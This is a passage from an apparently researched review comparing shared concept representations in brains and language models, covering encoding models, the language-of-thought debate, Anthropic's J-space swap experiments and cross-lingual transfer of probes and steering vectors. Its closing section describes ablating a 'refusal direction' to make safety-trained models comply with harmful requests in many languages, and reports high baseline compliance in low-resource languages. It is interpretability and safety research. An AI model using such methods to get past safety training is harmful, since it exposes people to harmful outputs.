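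BridgeTower's vectors for images and text may differ by a linear transformation, so Tang and colleagues used a separate collection of captioned photographs to fit maps between them in both directions. Successful transfer therefore requires the image and text geometries to match after fitting, but the network need not represent images and text in the same location.

The story model predicted responses to films in many parietal, temporal and frontal areas, outside the regions that process sight, sound and movement directly. In many of these voxels it did nearly as well as a model fitted on films. The film model predicted responses to stories in similar areas, but much less accurately, and it generally did far worse than a model fitted on stories. The researchers point out that the stories contained more abstract concepts, such as emotions, and developed over 10 to 15 minutes, while the film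 clips lasted 10 to 20 seconds. The difference between the two directions might therefore come from the materials rather than the brain.

In visual cortex, the predictions were worse than chance in a consistent way, because voxels whose activity the model expected to rise tended to fall. The researchers used some of the scans to identify these voxels, reversed the sign of their weights and tested the result on the remaining scans. They also repeated the experiment with separate text and image models, RoBERTa and ViT, which BridgeTower's developers had used as its starting point. These are the correlations averaged over all cortical voxels and all five people:

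| Features | Stories to films | Films to stories |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeTower, signs unchanged | 0.0053 | 0.0031 |
| BridgeTower, signs corrected | 0.0230 | 0.0097 |
| Separate text and image models | 0.0219 | 0.0074 |

The averages are small partly because they include many voxels that respond to neither stories nor films. If the correction only made negative scores positive, more than a third of each corrected average comes from voxels with reversed signs. Those voxels carry related information in the two modalities but respond to a concept differently in each.

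Tang and colleagues conclude that training on images and text together gives BridgeTower connections between the modalities that a linear map cannot supply. The evidence is stronger for transfer from films to stories. From stories to films, the gain over separate models was only 5% and, with five participants, barely reached statistical significance (t = 2.14, threshold 2.13). Separately trained models with a fitted linear map did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the useful correspondence does not depend on joint training.

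The researchers then looked for the features responsible for transfer by finding the main directions along which the story model's weights varied between voxels. The first direction separated people and social interaction from places and objects. For three of the first ten directions, the story and film models had similar patterns of weights across voxels that both models predicted well. Across voxels that only one model predicted well, the patterns were not similar for any of the ten.

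### Matching maps at the edge of visual cortex

The recordings came from a project at the University of California, Berkeley, in which Popham compared visual and linguistic maps of eleven people's brains. The work was published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2021. Tang and colleagues reused data from this project, so their result is not an independent replication.

Popham described the stories and films with word vectors based on co-occurrence counts rather than with a neural network. Each word's vector recorded how often the word occurred near each of 985 common words in a large collection of text. For the films, an observer labelled the objects and actions in every second, other people wrote short descriptions, and she averaged the vectors of the words they used. She then fitted one encoding model to each person's brain recordings from the stories and another to their recordings from the films.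 Each model also included simple features, such as movement in the films and the rate of speech in the stories, so that their effects would not be attributed to the semantic features.

Near the front edge of visual cortex, the two maps matched. Voxels just behind the border that responded to a category in films usually had neighbours just in front of it that responded to the same category in stories. Quanta Magazine's *New Map of Meaning in the Brain Changes Ideas About Memory* (2022) describes an example in an area that responds to places. The back of this area responded only to pictures of places, the middle to both pictures and words, and the front edge only to words such as "apartment" and "farm".

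To test whether this was a general pattern, Popham examined thousands of points near the border. She drew lines in every direction through each point and checked whether the response to a concept in films weakened along the line while the response to the same concept in stories strengthened. For comparison, she replaced one modality's weights with weights from elsewhere in the same person's brain. She developed the method on the first five people and analysed the other six only once it was final. All eleven had significant shifts from vision to language along almost the whole border. The exceptions were areas with poor fMRI signal and a section that responded to mental concepts in the stories, concepts that the film labels did not include.

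This is good evidence for matching maps in language and vision, but the matching categories are more often in neighbouring voxels than in the same voxels. Popham found voxels with similar weights for films and stories mainly in the precuneus and angular gyrus, two areas towards the back of the brain. She suggests that a row of convergence zones along the border carries visual information to language areas without first passing through the anterior temporal lobe. Nearby areas are more likely to have direct connections, but the scans could not show whether these areas did.

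### Later results from pictures, films and language models

More recent studies support the idea that seeing and reading overlap in the brain. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* describes an experiment in which people looked at pictures or read captions. It used decoders, which do the reverse of encoding models and identify a stimulus from brain activity. Decoders that used activity in high-level visual areas performed well on both pictures and captions. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, also report that these areas align with large language models.

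*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) looked for voxels that responded consistently to a concept however the experimenters presented it. Some of these voxels were in regions that hardly responded to a standard test for language areas. All 15 language and vision-language models tested aligned significantly with these regions. Alignment differed little between models, which the researchers attribute to the flexibility of their fitting method. Larger models were no more similar in geometry to these regions than smaller models of the same design.

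That last result counts against a simple extension of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to brains. López-Cardona and colleagues review further evidence on model size and find it mixed. One study found that prediction of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size. In another, which compared trained models with untrained ones that had vectors of the same length, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. They conclude that the evidence supports the hypothesis overall, but the second result suggests that some of the apparent improvement comes from giving the regression more features.

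Studies of films with sound often find that multimodal features predict brain activity better than features from one modality. *TRIBE* (2025), which combines text, audio and video, reports average correlations of 0.22 for text alone, 0.25 for video alone and 0.30 for the two together. The full model outperformed the best single modality by up to 30% in some areas that combine information, but did worse than video alone in primary visual cortex. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) also finds that multimodal models do better in several language, visual and auditory regions, and attributes only part of this advantage to the video and audio features.

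Combining modalities can produce these gains because each supplies information that the other lacks, even if no voxel represents a concept in the same way in both. Tang and colleagues' transfer test is more relevant to a shared code because the model has to predict responses to a modality it was not fitted on.

### Damaging a multilingual model

Encoding models can also help show which parts of a network contribute to its match with the brain. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with brain recordings from 112 people who had each listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their native language. They were 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers. The researchers fitted encoding models to the final-layer vectors of six models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral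 families.

To find important parameters, they trained each model further on novels in each language separately and scored every parameter θ by

I(θ) = |θ| × Σ |∂L/∂θ|

where L is the error in predicting the next word and the sum runs over the training steps. A parameter scores highly if it is large and small changes to it would strongly affect the error. They defined the shared "core" as the 1% of parameters with the highest total score over the three languages. The parameters specific to a language were the 1% whose rank in that language most exceeded their highest rank in either of the others. The first definition is loose, because a parameter with a very high score in just one language could have a high total.

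Setting the core parameters to zero reduced the average correlation with brain activity by 60%. The drop was largest in areas that usually respond to language, and it was smaller for French than for English and Chinese. Removing the parameters specific to one language had a smaller effect, mostly on predictions for native speakers of that language. Removing English or French parameters affected predictions for English and French speakers more than for Chinese speakers. Cui and colleagues conclude that the match with brain activity depends on a shared core with some language-specific additions.

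Removing the core damaged more than shared concepts. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, perplexity rose from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million, far worse than choosing words at random from its vocabulary. The states for the three languages, which had formed separate clusters, largely overlapped afterwards, a sign of damage rather than a better shared code. The researchers compared the results with removing random parameters, but acknowledge that this does not fully rule out general damage as the cause. A stronger control would remove other parameters until the model became equally bad at predicting text, then check whether prediction of brain activity fell by the same amount.

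The study's use of the final layer probably understates what the languages share, because other multilingual models have their most language-specific features in the last layers. Each participant also heard only one language, and the French recordings came from a different type of scanner. The study can therefore show that one set of parameters helps to predict activity in three groups of people, but not that any person's brain represents two languages alike. Fitting a model on a bilingual person's responses to one language and testing it on the other would address this more directly.

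### Does transfer imply an amodal hub?

A voxel could pass the transfer test without representing concepts amodally. The direction that separates people from places accounted for the most variation in Tang and colleagues' story model, and a distinction this rough may be enough for some transfer. If a voxel responded to moving bodies in films and to characters' intentions in stories, for example, a single "people" feature would predict both responses. Koepke and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared image and text models. Testing transfer among people only, or among different animals, would show whether the agreement between language and vision in the brain extends to finer distinctions.

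Listeners may also picture what they hear, and people watching a silent film may describe it to themselves, so transfer could reflect imagery or inner speech that follows understanding. The forward shift of Popham's language map fits this explanation well, since Quanta Magazine reports that several studies found the same shift when people remembered or imagined a picture instead of looking at it. fMRI is too slow to show easily whether a voxel's response is part of understanding a word or comes from an image that the word brings to mind a moment later.

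However, conscious visual imagery cannot account for every response to words in visual areas. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* found that activity in V5/MT, an area that normally processes visual motion, differed between nouns and verbs. The paper proposes that higher-level regions retrieve a word's meaning and send its physical properties back to visual areas, and that this process may occur even in people who have never seen. If so, a visual area could respond to both words and pictures because it receives signals from a shared hub elsewhere.

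Accurate prediction does not show that a network and a brain work in the same way. Cui and colleagues' models kept about 40% of their average correlation with brain activity after losing their core parameters, although the loss ruined at least one model's ability to predict text. The surviving features may encode which words occurred and when, which helps to predict brain activity whether or not the network can understand a story. Cui and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the cortex runs the same algorithm as a transformer.

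The anterior temporal lobe is also hard to study with ordinary fMRI because nearby air-filled sinuses distort the magnetic field and weaken the signal. Popham's scans used settings that suited the cortex as a whole, and she says her results cannot determine what this region represents. Transfer in parietal and frontal areas could therefore reflect several convergence zones, a single hub that sends information to those areas, or both. Popham suggests that connections at the edge of visual cortex link what people see to words, while the anterior temporal lobe gives access to stored knowledge. Lambon Ralph and colleagues cite distortion-corrected fMRI studies that detect responses to words, pictures and sounds in the proposed hub. Fitting encoding models to such recordings and testing them across stories and films would show whether responses in the proposed hub also transfer.

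## Whether a shared space is a language of thought

An encoding model that transfers from stories to films shows that some brain areas respond to related content in both, but not whether the brain combines that content into thoughts. Similar findings about language models have led to bolder claims. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude has "a kind of universal 'language of thought'", citing overlap between the circuits it uses to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. That overlap is good evidence of shared concepts, but "language of thought" is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's phrase, and he meant something more demanding by it.

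### Fodor's hypothesis and its six marks

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that thinking is computation and that computation needs a medium. He proposed that the medium consists of inner symbols, which combine by syntactic rules into something like sentences. Part of the case for this is that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Someone who can think that Ann loves Bo, for example, can also think that Bo loves Ann. An inner language would explain this symmetry, known as systematicity, because the two thoughts would arrange the same symbols differently. *Explainability Through Systematicity* points out that Fodor regarded the symmetry as an empirical fact about people, not a logical necessity.

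Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, list six marks of such a language:

| Mark | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts stand for a thing and for each of its properties | One can delete "square" from "pink square object" and keep "pink", but in a picture one patch shows both |
| Role-filler independence | A role stays the same whoever fills it, and a filler stays the same in any role | "Ann" is the same symbol whether Ann is the lover or the beloved |
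| Predicate-argument structure | A predicate applies to an argument, and the result is true or false | "Ann smokes" has this structure, but a single unit that stands for the whole fact does not |
| Logical operators | Symbols such as "not", "and", "or" and "if" combine with other symbols | From "A or B" and "not A", a rule derives B, whatever A and B stand for |
| Inferential promiscuity | Inferences can use the representation automatically, without natural language | A person draws a conclusion without putting the steps into words |
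| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for a category without sensory detail | A symbol means "bottle" but gives no particular shape or colour |

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat the marks of a language of thought as matters of degree, so a format can be more or less like a language. They think many of the marks, perhaps all, are not strictly necessary, but they expect them to occur together. Structure alone does not make a format a language of thought, since pictures and maps also have structure.

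In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, a reply to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, Chalmers separates a weaker hypothesis from a stronger one. The weaker, representational hypothesis is only that thoughts have sentence-like structure, so that "Biden" and "president" combine into "Biden is president" and can recombine in other thoughts. The computational hypothesis, which Chalmers attributes to Fodor, adds that the mind computes directly with the symbols that make up these thoughts, so the smallest units of meaning are also the smallest units of computation. Neural networks usually don't meet this condition, because they compute with individual units that seldom represent anything we can name.

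Chalmers accepts the representational version and rejects the computational one. He thinks large language models arguably have structured representations of facts such as "Biden is president", while their processing is below the level of symbols. If he is right, the six marks are the relevant standard for these models, since he reads the marks as belonging to the representational version.

### From a shared space to an inner language

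To conclude that a shared space is an amodal language of thought, one needs four premises:

1. Inputs in different languages or modalities reach a common representation.
2. That representation is not in the format of any of the inputs.
3. It has parts that combine by a syntax.
4. The model's processing depends on that syntax.

CKA, neighbour overlap and retrieval provide evidence only about whether there is a common representation. The evidence for one is strongest for common nouns in multilingual models, where Dumas and colleagues could replace a word's hidden state with an average over several languages. The evidence is weaker for images and text, where experimenters have exchanged single concepts, in some cases only after fitting a mapping. Separately trained models match at best in geometry, so they have no common representation until someone fits a mapping between them.

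### Is the medium English?

A representation that all languages share could still be in the format of one of them. Logit-lens readings suggest that this format is English in models trained mainly on English, but other probes show less of it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the intermediate layers, alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for these words with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". They conclude that the model in some sense "thinks in English".

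The arithmetic of the swap makes this conclusion less secure. A swap measures how much of two directions, v(big) and v(long), a hidden state contains, and then exchanges the two amounts, c(big) and c(long). The state changes by

(c(big) − c(long)) × (v(long) − v(big))

Suppose each direction is the sum of a concept part and an English part. Both directions have the same English part, so it cancels in the second bracket, and the swap changes only the concept. The result could occur if the model's internal medium is English, but also if the model uses the kind of language-neutral concepts near English words that Wendler and colleagues proposed for Llama 2.

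Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes the inner workspace found in Claude as built almost entirely of words. The proposed explanation is that Claude can act only by producing words. The full paper predicts that models that also generate images could develop a visual component. But the Jacobian lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it could not have detected a picture-like format even if one existed.

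If the medium of the shared space were English, that would count more against calling the space "amodal" than against calling it a "language of thought". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that an inner language could belong to a single modality, with its own symbols and rules, though they count theorists who reduce sentence-like thought to natural language among their opponents. Whole English sentences would supply the missing syntax, but the lens shows only an unordered set of English words.

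### Shared but without syntax

A shared space without syntax is easy to construct. For example, a system could represent a sentence by adding up the vectors of its concepts, where Ann is (1, 0, 0), Bo is (0, 1, 0) and loving is (0, 0, 1). "Ann loves Bo" and "Bo loves Ann" would then both be (1, 1, 1), as would their French, Chinese and Arabic translations.

This store is shared in all five senses. Translations have the same number of dimensions, the same geometry, the same location and the same active features, and swapping one language's vector for another's changes nothing. The store would also pass a retrieval test that included only one of the two sentences, but it does not record who loves whom.

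The store could avoid the confusion by assigning each sentence its own arbitrary point, shared with its translations. The two sentences would then have different points, but the points would still have no parts. The store might contain "Ann loves Bo" and lack "Bo loves Ann", so it would not be systematic.

Some real models do better than the adding store. In most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" lay closer to descriptions with the names in the right roles than in the wrong ones. A store with arbitrary points could also pass this test, so the result shows that these models represent roles, but not that they do so with reusable parts.

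A transformer has separate constituents in one sense, because it keeps a vector for each token. Chalmers makes a similar point about word embeddings, where "Biden is president" can be a sequence of separate vectors. But the vectors follow the word order of the input, which varies by language. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence, while English puts it in the middle. A syntax common to all languages would have to mark roles by something other than word order.

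### Binding fillers to roles

One way to mark roles is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of a role vector by every entry of a filler vector and arranges the results in a table. Suppose the lover role is (1, 0), the beloved role is (0, 1), Ann is (1, 0) and Bo is (0, 1). Adding the tables for the two role-filler pairs gives

Ann loves Bo: rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)

Bo loves Ann: rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

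The top row contains the lover's vector, and the bottom row contains the beloved's. A later layer can identify the lover, whoever it is, by reading the top row.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that networks of this kind only simulate composition, because the original elements do not keep their identity. In the example, written as lists of four numbers, Ann as lover is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Ann as beloved is (0, 0, 1, 0), so the cosine between them is 0. But reading the row for her role returns the same vector for Ann in both cases.

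*A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, a paper on human vision, defines role-filler independence as the ability to bind arbitrary entities to distinct roles while preserving the identity of both. The dispute over tensor products is therefore partly about whether a filler counts as preserved if a fixed operation can recover it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model represents a name or trait in one format when it belongs to the entity under discussion and in another when it belongs to an entity mentioned earlier. The model could answer explicit questions only from the format for the current entity. This suggests that models have something like slots for binding information to entities. But the format of the information changes with the slot, which fits the tensor-product picture better than the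 idea of a symbol that stays the same in every role. Being the current topic is also a different kind of role from being the lover in a sentence.

A more direct test would be to find the direction for "Ann" in sentences where she is the lover, insert it where the model represents the beloved, and check whether the model then treats Ann as the beloved.

### What Anthropic found in the J-space

Anthropic's researchers drew on global workspace theory, according to which the brain's specialised systems work unconsciously and share selected information through a small common workspace. Their candidate for such a workspace in Claude is the J-space, the part of a hidden state that can be built from a few of the Jacobian lens's directions, usually no more than 25. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

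They first tested whether the model can report what is in the J-space. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and swapping this direction for the "Rugby" direction changed the answer to rugby. Some connection between these directions and the model's answers is built into the lens.

The researchers next tested control by asking the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the lens. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven".

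Researchers tested reasoning with questions that have an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the unstated "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These results would mean little if any direction related to the concept worked equally well. The researchers therefore derived a vector for each concept without using the lens, from the model's average states on prompts about it, and split the vector into a J-space part and a remainder. They then repeated the swaps with each part:

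| | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the concept vector's variance in the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success with the lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| Success with the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |

An intervention succeeded on the naming task if the new item entered the model's top five answers, and on the two-step questions if the new answer came first. Changing the remainder, which holds most of the variance, had much less effect. When the researchers also kept the relevant J-space contents at their original values, the success rate from changing the remainder fell to zero for naming and 6% for the questions. This is strong evidence that the model uses the J-space directions for both tasks.

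Much of Claude's processing bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical.

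### Do the swaps show inferential promiscuity?

The experiment most relevant to inference tested whether different operations can use the same concept. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and Claude answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. They then tested 16 such operations, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. The swap gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

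This is evidence for a form of inferential promiscuity, because one representation can serve as the argument of several functions, including functions that had not been mentioned when the model read the word. The network makes the inference before it writes anything, which fits Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' requirement that inference be automatic. By "automatic" they mean that the rules are built into the system and need no conscious control. Anthropic's researchers use the word differently, for tasks that do not need the J-space, such as continuing a text.

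The success rate is low for a symbol that any rule can use. Country names worked best and number words worst, although a formal rule should work the same whatever its symbols stand for. The researchers found that swaps mostly failed when the original concept was weak in the J-space. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the lens's directions for number words, in which case the failures would come from the lens rather than the model.

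None of these swaps shows that processing depends on syntax, because they replace a concept and leave the structure of the problem alone. The closest evidence comes from the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", for which the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Patching experiments confirmed that each value mattered at the depth where it appeared. This order follows the brackets, since without them the correct intermediate values would be 34 and 38, and the answer would be 45. Running both versions with the same numbers would show whether the brackets determine the order. Even then, the result might reflect a circuit for arithmetic expressions and not a general sensitivity to structure.

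The evidence on negation is also mixed. A concept appeared in the J-space less often when the researchers told the model to ignore it than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. A list of active concepts cannot distinguish "oranges" from "not oranges" unless something else marks the negation.

Some evidence suggests that a model can use the same concept for opposite purposes. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from early workspace layers made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked. Removing the direction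 from later layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The early representation therefore seems to help the model rule out an answer, as a negated symbol would. But an inhibitory connection could have the same effect without any symbol for "not".

### Discrete symbols or a neighbourhood of words

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired Anthropic's study, wrote a commentary on it at Anthropic's invitation. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research and see the J-space as a close functional parallel to the human workspace, particularly in its selectivity, its role in report and its use by many other processes. But they also note that transformers lack the recurrent loops the brain uses to sustain a thought, and that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of a conversation.

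Activity in the J-space is "spiky", meaning that most words have scores near the average and a few have very high ones. Dehaene and Naccache suggest a parallel with the human workspace. They believe it acquired a quasi-symbolic language of thought, in which continuous brain activity behaves in an all-or-none way and combines into the structures of language, mathematics and music. They would expect spiky activity from any continuous system that emulates discrete symbols, and say that the parallel deserves further study. However, the adding store could also have spiky activity, with high scores only for Ann, Bo and loving, so spikiness is at most evidence for discrete constituents.

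Anthropic's researchers provided better evidence of discreteness by feeding the model blended inputs. They replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of the embeddings of countries A and B:

(1 − α) e(B) + α e(A)

As α rose from 0 to 1, the state in the early layers moved gradually from B to A. From about 38% of the way through the model onward, the state stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other as α increased. The model therefore carries forward one country rather than a blend of two. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for this kind of test because they regard sudden, all-or-none entry as a signature of conscious access in the brain.

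Other results make the contents look less like separate symbols. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean", none of which had appeared. After a few animals, it showed nearly all 80 words in the animal list, including those the model had not yet read. When the listed words were unrelated, only about six were present at once, and only one or two in any single layer. The researchers conclude that the model represents the shared category by activating many of its members. In a language of thought, the symbol for "whale" would mean that the thought was about whales, but here it seems to help indicate a region of meaning.

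The estimate of 25 active directions therefore overstates the number of separate ideas. Dehaene and Naccache compare the estimate with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, and suggest that the contents may be closer to one state of mind than to dozens of independent thoughts. Having few unrelated ideas does not by itself rule out a language of thought, since "Ann loves Bo" needs only three symbols, and attention can retrieve others from earlier tokens.

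The lens may also miss structure, and the researchers acknowledge that the model might assign roles to concepts or organise them by a richer grammar. They have begun to derive directions for multi-token phrases, which would help with concepts such as "prompt injection" but would not show how concepts combine. Most of their experiments were on Claude, which outsiders cannot inspect in the same way. However, Anthropic reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

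### Other formats a shared space might have

The evidence is compatible with several formats for the shared states. Amodal symbols would be expected to work in any language, switch on and off cleanly and be used in many inferences, and some of the shared states do this. But the experiments have not found a syntax that combines them.

A format anchored in language would explain why the J-space consists of words and why some vision-language models, such as LLaVA, move image states towards text in their later layers. The format could instead be multimodal, with the representation of a dog keeping visual and verbal components side by side. This would explain why models can usually tell whether information came from an image or a caption, although a separate label for the source would also explain it.

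A map-like geometry would represent information through distances and directions, without needing symbols or predicates. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, drawing on earlier philosophers, point out that moving a marker on a map changes its relations to everything else on the map at once. By contrast, replacing Bo with another person in "Ann loves Bo" changes only who is loved. Matching geometry between models is direct evidence of map-like organisation, and the cluster of sea words around "shark" is also consistent with it.

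Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that one mind may use several formats. A model could likewise use a similarity space for most purposes and more symbol-like states for two-step questions. The current evidence best supports reusable concepts in a space organised by similarity that leans towards words.

### What the shared states are about

All of these readings assume that the states have definite contents, which Fodor's own disjunction problem calls into question. A state that responds to dogs, and also to horses in poor light, could represent "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light". Landau and Keren argue that alignment between models cannot settle which one it represents.

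Sharing across languages and modalities narrows down what a state could stand for. If the words "dog" and "chien" and a photograph of a dog all produce the same state, it probably doesn't stand for an English spelling or a pattern of pixels. It could still stand for "dog, or horse in poor light", since a photograph of a dimly lit horse can produce the same state and lead to the same inferences.

Landau and Keren consider teleosemantics, which ties content to function. On the classical version, a state represents what evolution selected it to indicate, so a frog's or a person's states have content because of their evolutionary history. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment is a problem for this view. In it, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person, who behaves like the original but has no evolutionary past. Language models have no evolutionary past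 either, and it seems wrong to deny them content for that reason alone. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's theory, on which a system can acquire content by learning from feedback until its states reliably guide successful behaviour. They add that a state's content depends on the parts of the system that use it.

Swap experiments are evidence of this kind of use. By construction, the direction for "spider" makes a model more likely to write "spider", so it might represent only the word. But later layers also use it to work out the number of legs, which suggests that it carries information about the animal, though it is less certain which animal. Many people wrongly call harvestmen spiders, and a model trained to predict text succeeds by following what people write. If its "spider" state responds to a description of a harvestman, the state might misrepresent the harvestman as a spider,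 or correctly represent it as something people call a spider.

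## What shared codes allow interpretability researchers to do

Researchers can build useful tools from a state such as "spider" without settling exactly what it stands for. These tools include probes (simple classifiers that detect a concept in hidden states), steering vectors and sparse feature dictionaries. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, note that researchers almost always extract the directions behind such tools from English and assume that they generalise. The assumption has three premises:

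1. A concept corresponds to a direction or sparse feature in a model's hidden states.
2. It is the same direction or feature in every language and modality.
3. The model uses it in the same way in all of them.

If all three are true, a tool built from English text will also work on Swahili text and photographs. Using it on another model also requires a map between the two models' embedding spaces.

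### How much sharing each tool needs

Suppose harmless requests in English have an average state of (0, 0) and harmful ones (2, 0). A researcher builds a probe that flags any state whose first coordinate is above 1, and a steering vector (2, 0) that moves a state from harmless to harmful. In a second language the averages are (−3, 5) and (−1, 5). The difference is still (2, 0), so the steering vector points the right way, but the probe flags neither average. In a third language the averages are (0, 0) and (0, 2). The difference is now (0, 2), so both tools fail.

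| Tool | Sharing it needs |
|---|---|
| Steering vector | Similar differences between states, and later layers that respond to them in the same way |
| Probe with a fixed threshold | Similar differences, and co-location along the probe's direction |
| Sparse feature dictionary | The same features active for the same concepts |
| Translator between two models' embeddings | Matching geometry and a way to find the map |

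### From text to images

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They describe the features as multilingual and as generalising to images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku supports the multilingual claim by tracing features for smallness and oppositeness across three languages.

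More recent tests on images use steering vectors. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six emotions in three vision-language models, one set from short stories and one from pictures. The story and picture vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. They then added a vector at every image position while the model processed a new photograph of a face. In Qwen3-VL-8B, picture vectors raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 4.96 and lowered that of the other five by 1.43 on average. Story vectors had similar effects, while random vectors of the same length had almost none.

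The effect was fairly specific. Steering changed the emotion Qwen3-VL named for 47% of the photographs in one collection, but changed the gender it named for only 2%.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three models that write text and draw pictures with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they averaged the difference between 100 pairs of opposites, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", or two edited versions of one picture. They added the vector while the model generated the other modality, and another model judged whether the output had changed as intended. Recovery is the transferred vector's success divided by that of a vector from the same modality as the output. These are averages over the three models and several ranges of layers:

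| Concept | Text vector, steering images | Image vector, steering text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Blue or red | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All eight concepts | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Recovery can exceed 1 without unusually good transfer. In two of the models, image vectors steered images poorly, so text vectors could outperform them with only a modest effect. Vectors for left and right hardly transferred at all, but most of them also failed within their own modality.

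These models resemble the second language in the toy example. In UniAR's middle layers, for example, the average happy picture was more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. Even so, for five of the eight concepts, the text and image directions had cosines of 0.14 to 0.60, far above the ±0.03 expected of random directions. An English probe with a fixed threshold could therefore fail on images in a model where an English steering vector works.

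Some vectors had effects that didn't match the original concept when transferred between text and images. A vector for formal versus colloquial language made UniAR generate images of people in more formal clothes. A vector derived from sharp and blurred pictures made its text shorter or longer, and the text sometimes mentioned blurriness.

### Probes in other languages

Probes for grammaticality transfer between languages, but unevenly. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained on English to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Without retraining, they generally did better in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese than judging sentences by the probability the model gave them. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026)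 tested five models in six languages and found that fewer probes worked across languages than within one, though every model had some that transferred.

The choice of layer can determine whether a probe transfers across languages. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for difficulty transferred best from shallow layers. Probes from the layer that worked best within one language performed substantially worse in other languages. The shallow layer was nearly as good for the original language, so a researcher who chooses a layer using only English data may lose transfer for a very small gain in English performance.

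### Refusal

Safety-trained models refuse many harmful requests. Earlier work traced this behaviour to a single direction in a model's internal states, the average state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Removing this direction makes the model comply, and adding it makes the model refuse. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested directions from English, and then from German, Chinese and Thai, on other languages. Removing a direction derived from any of these source languages brought compliance with harmful requests close to or above 90% in every target language.

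Of the 14 languages in that study, only Yoruba clearly had few resources for training language models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Before any intervention, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. A rise from 92% can't be large, so she divided each change by the room left for it:

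Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

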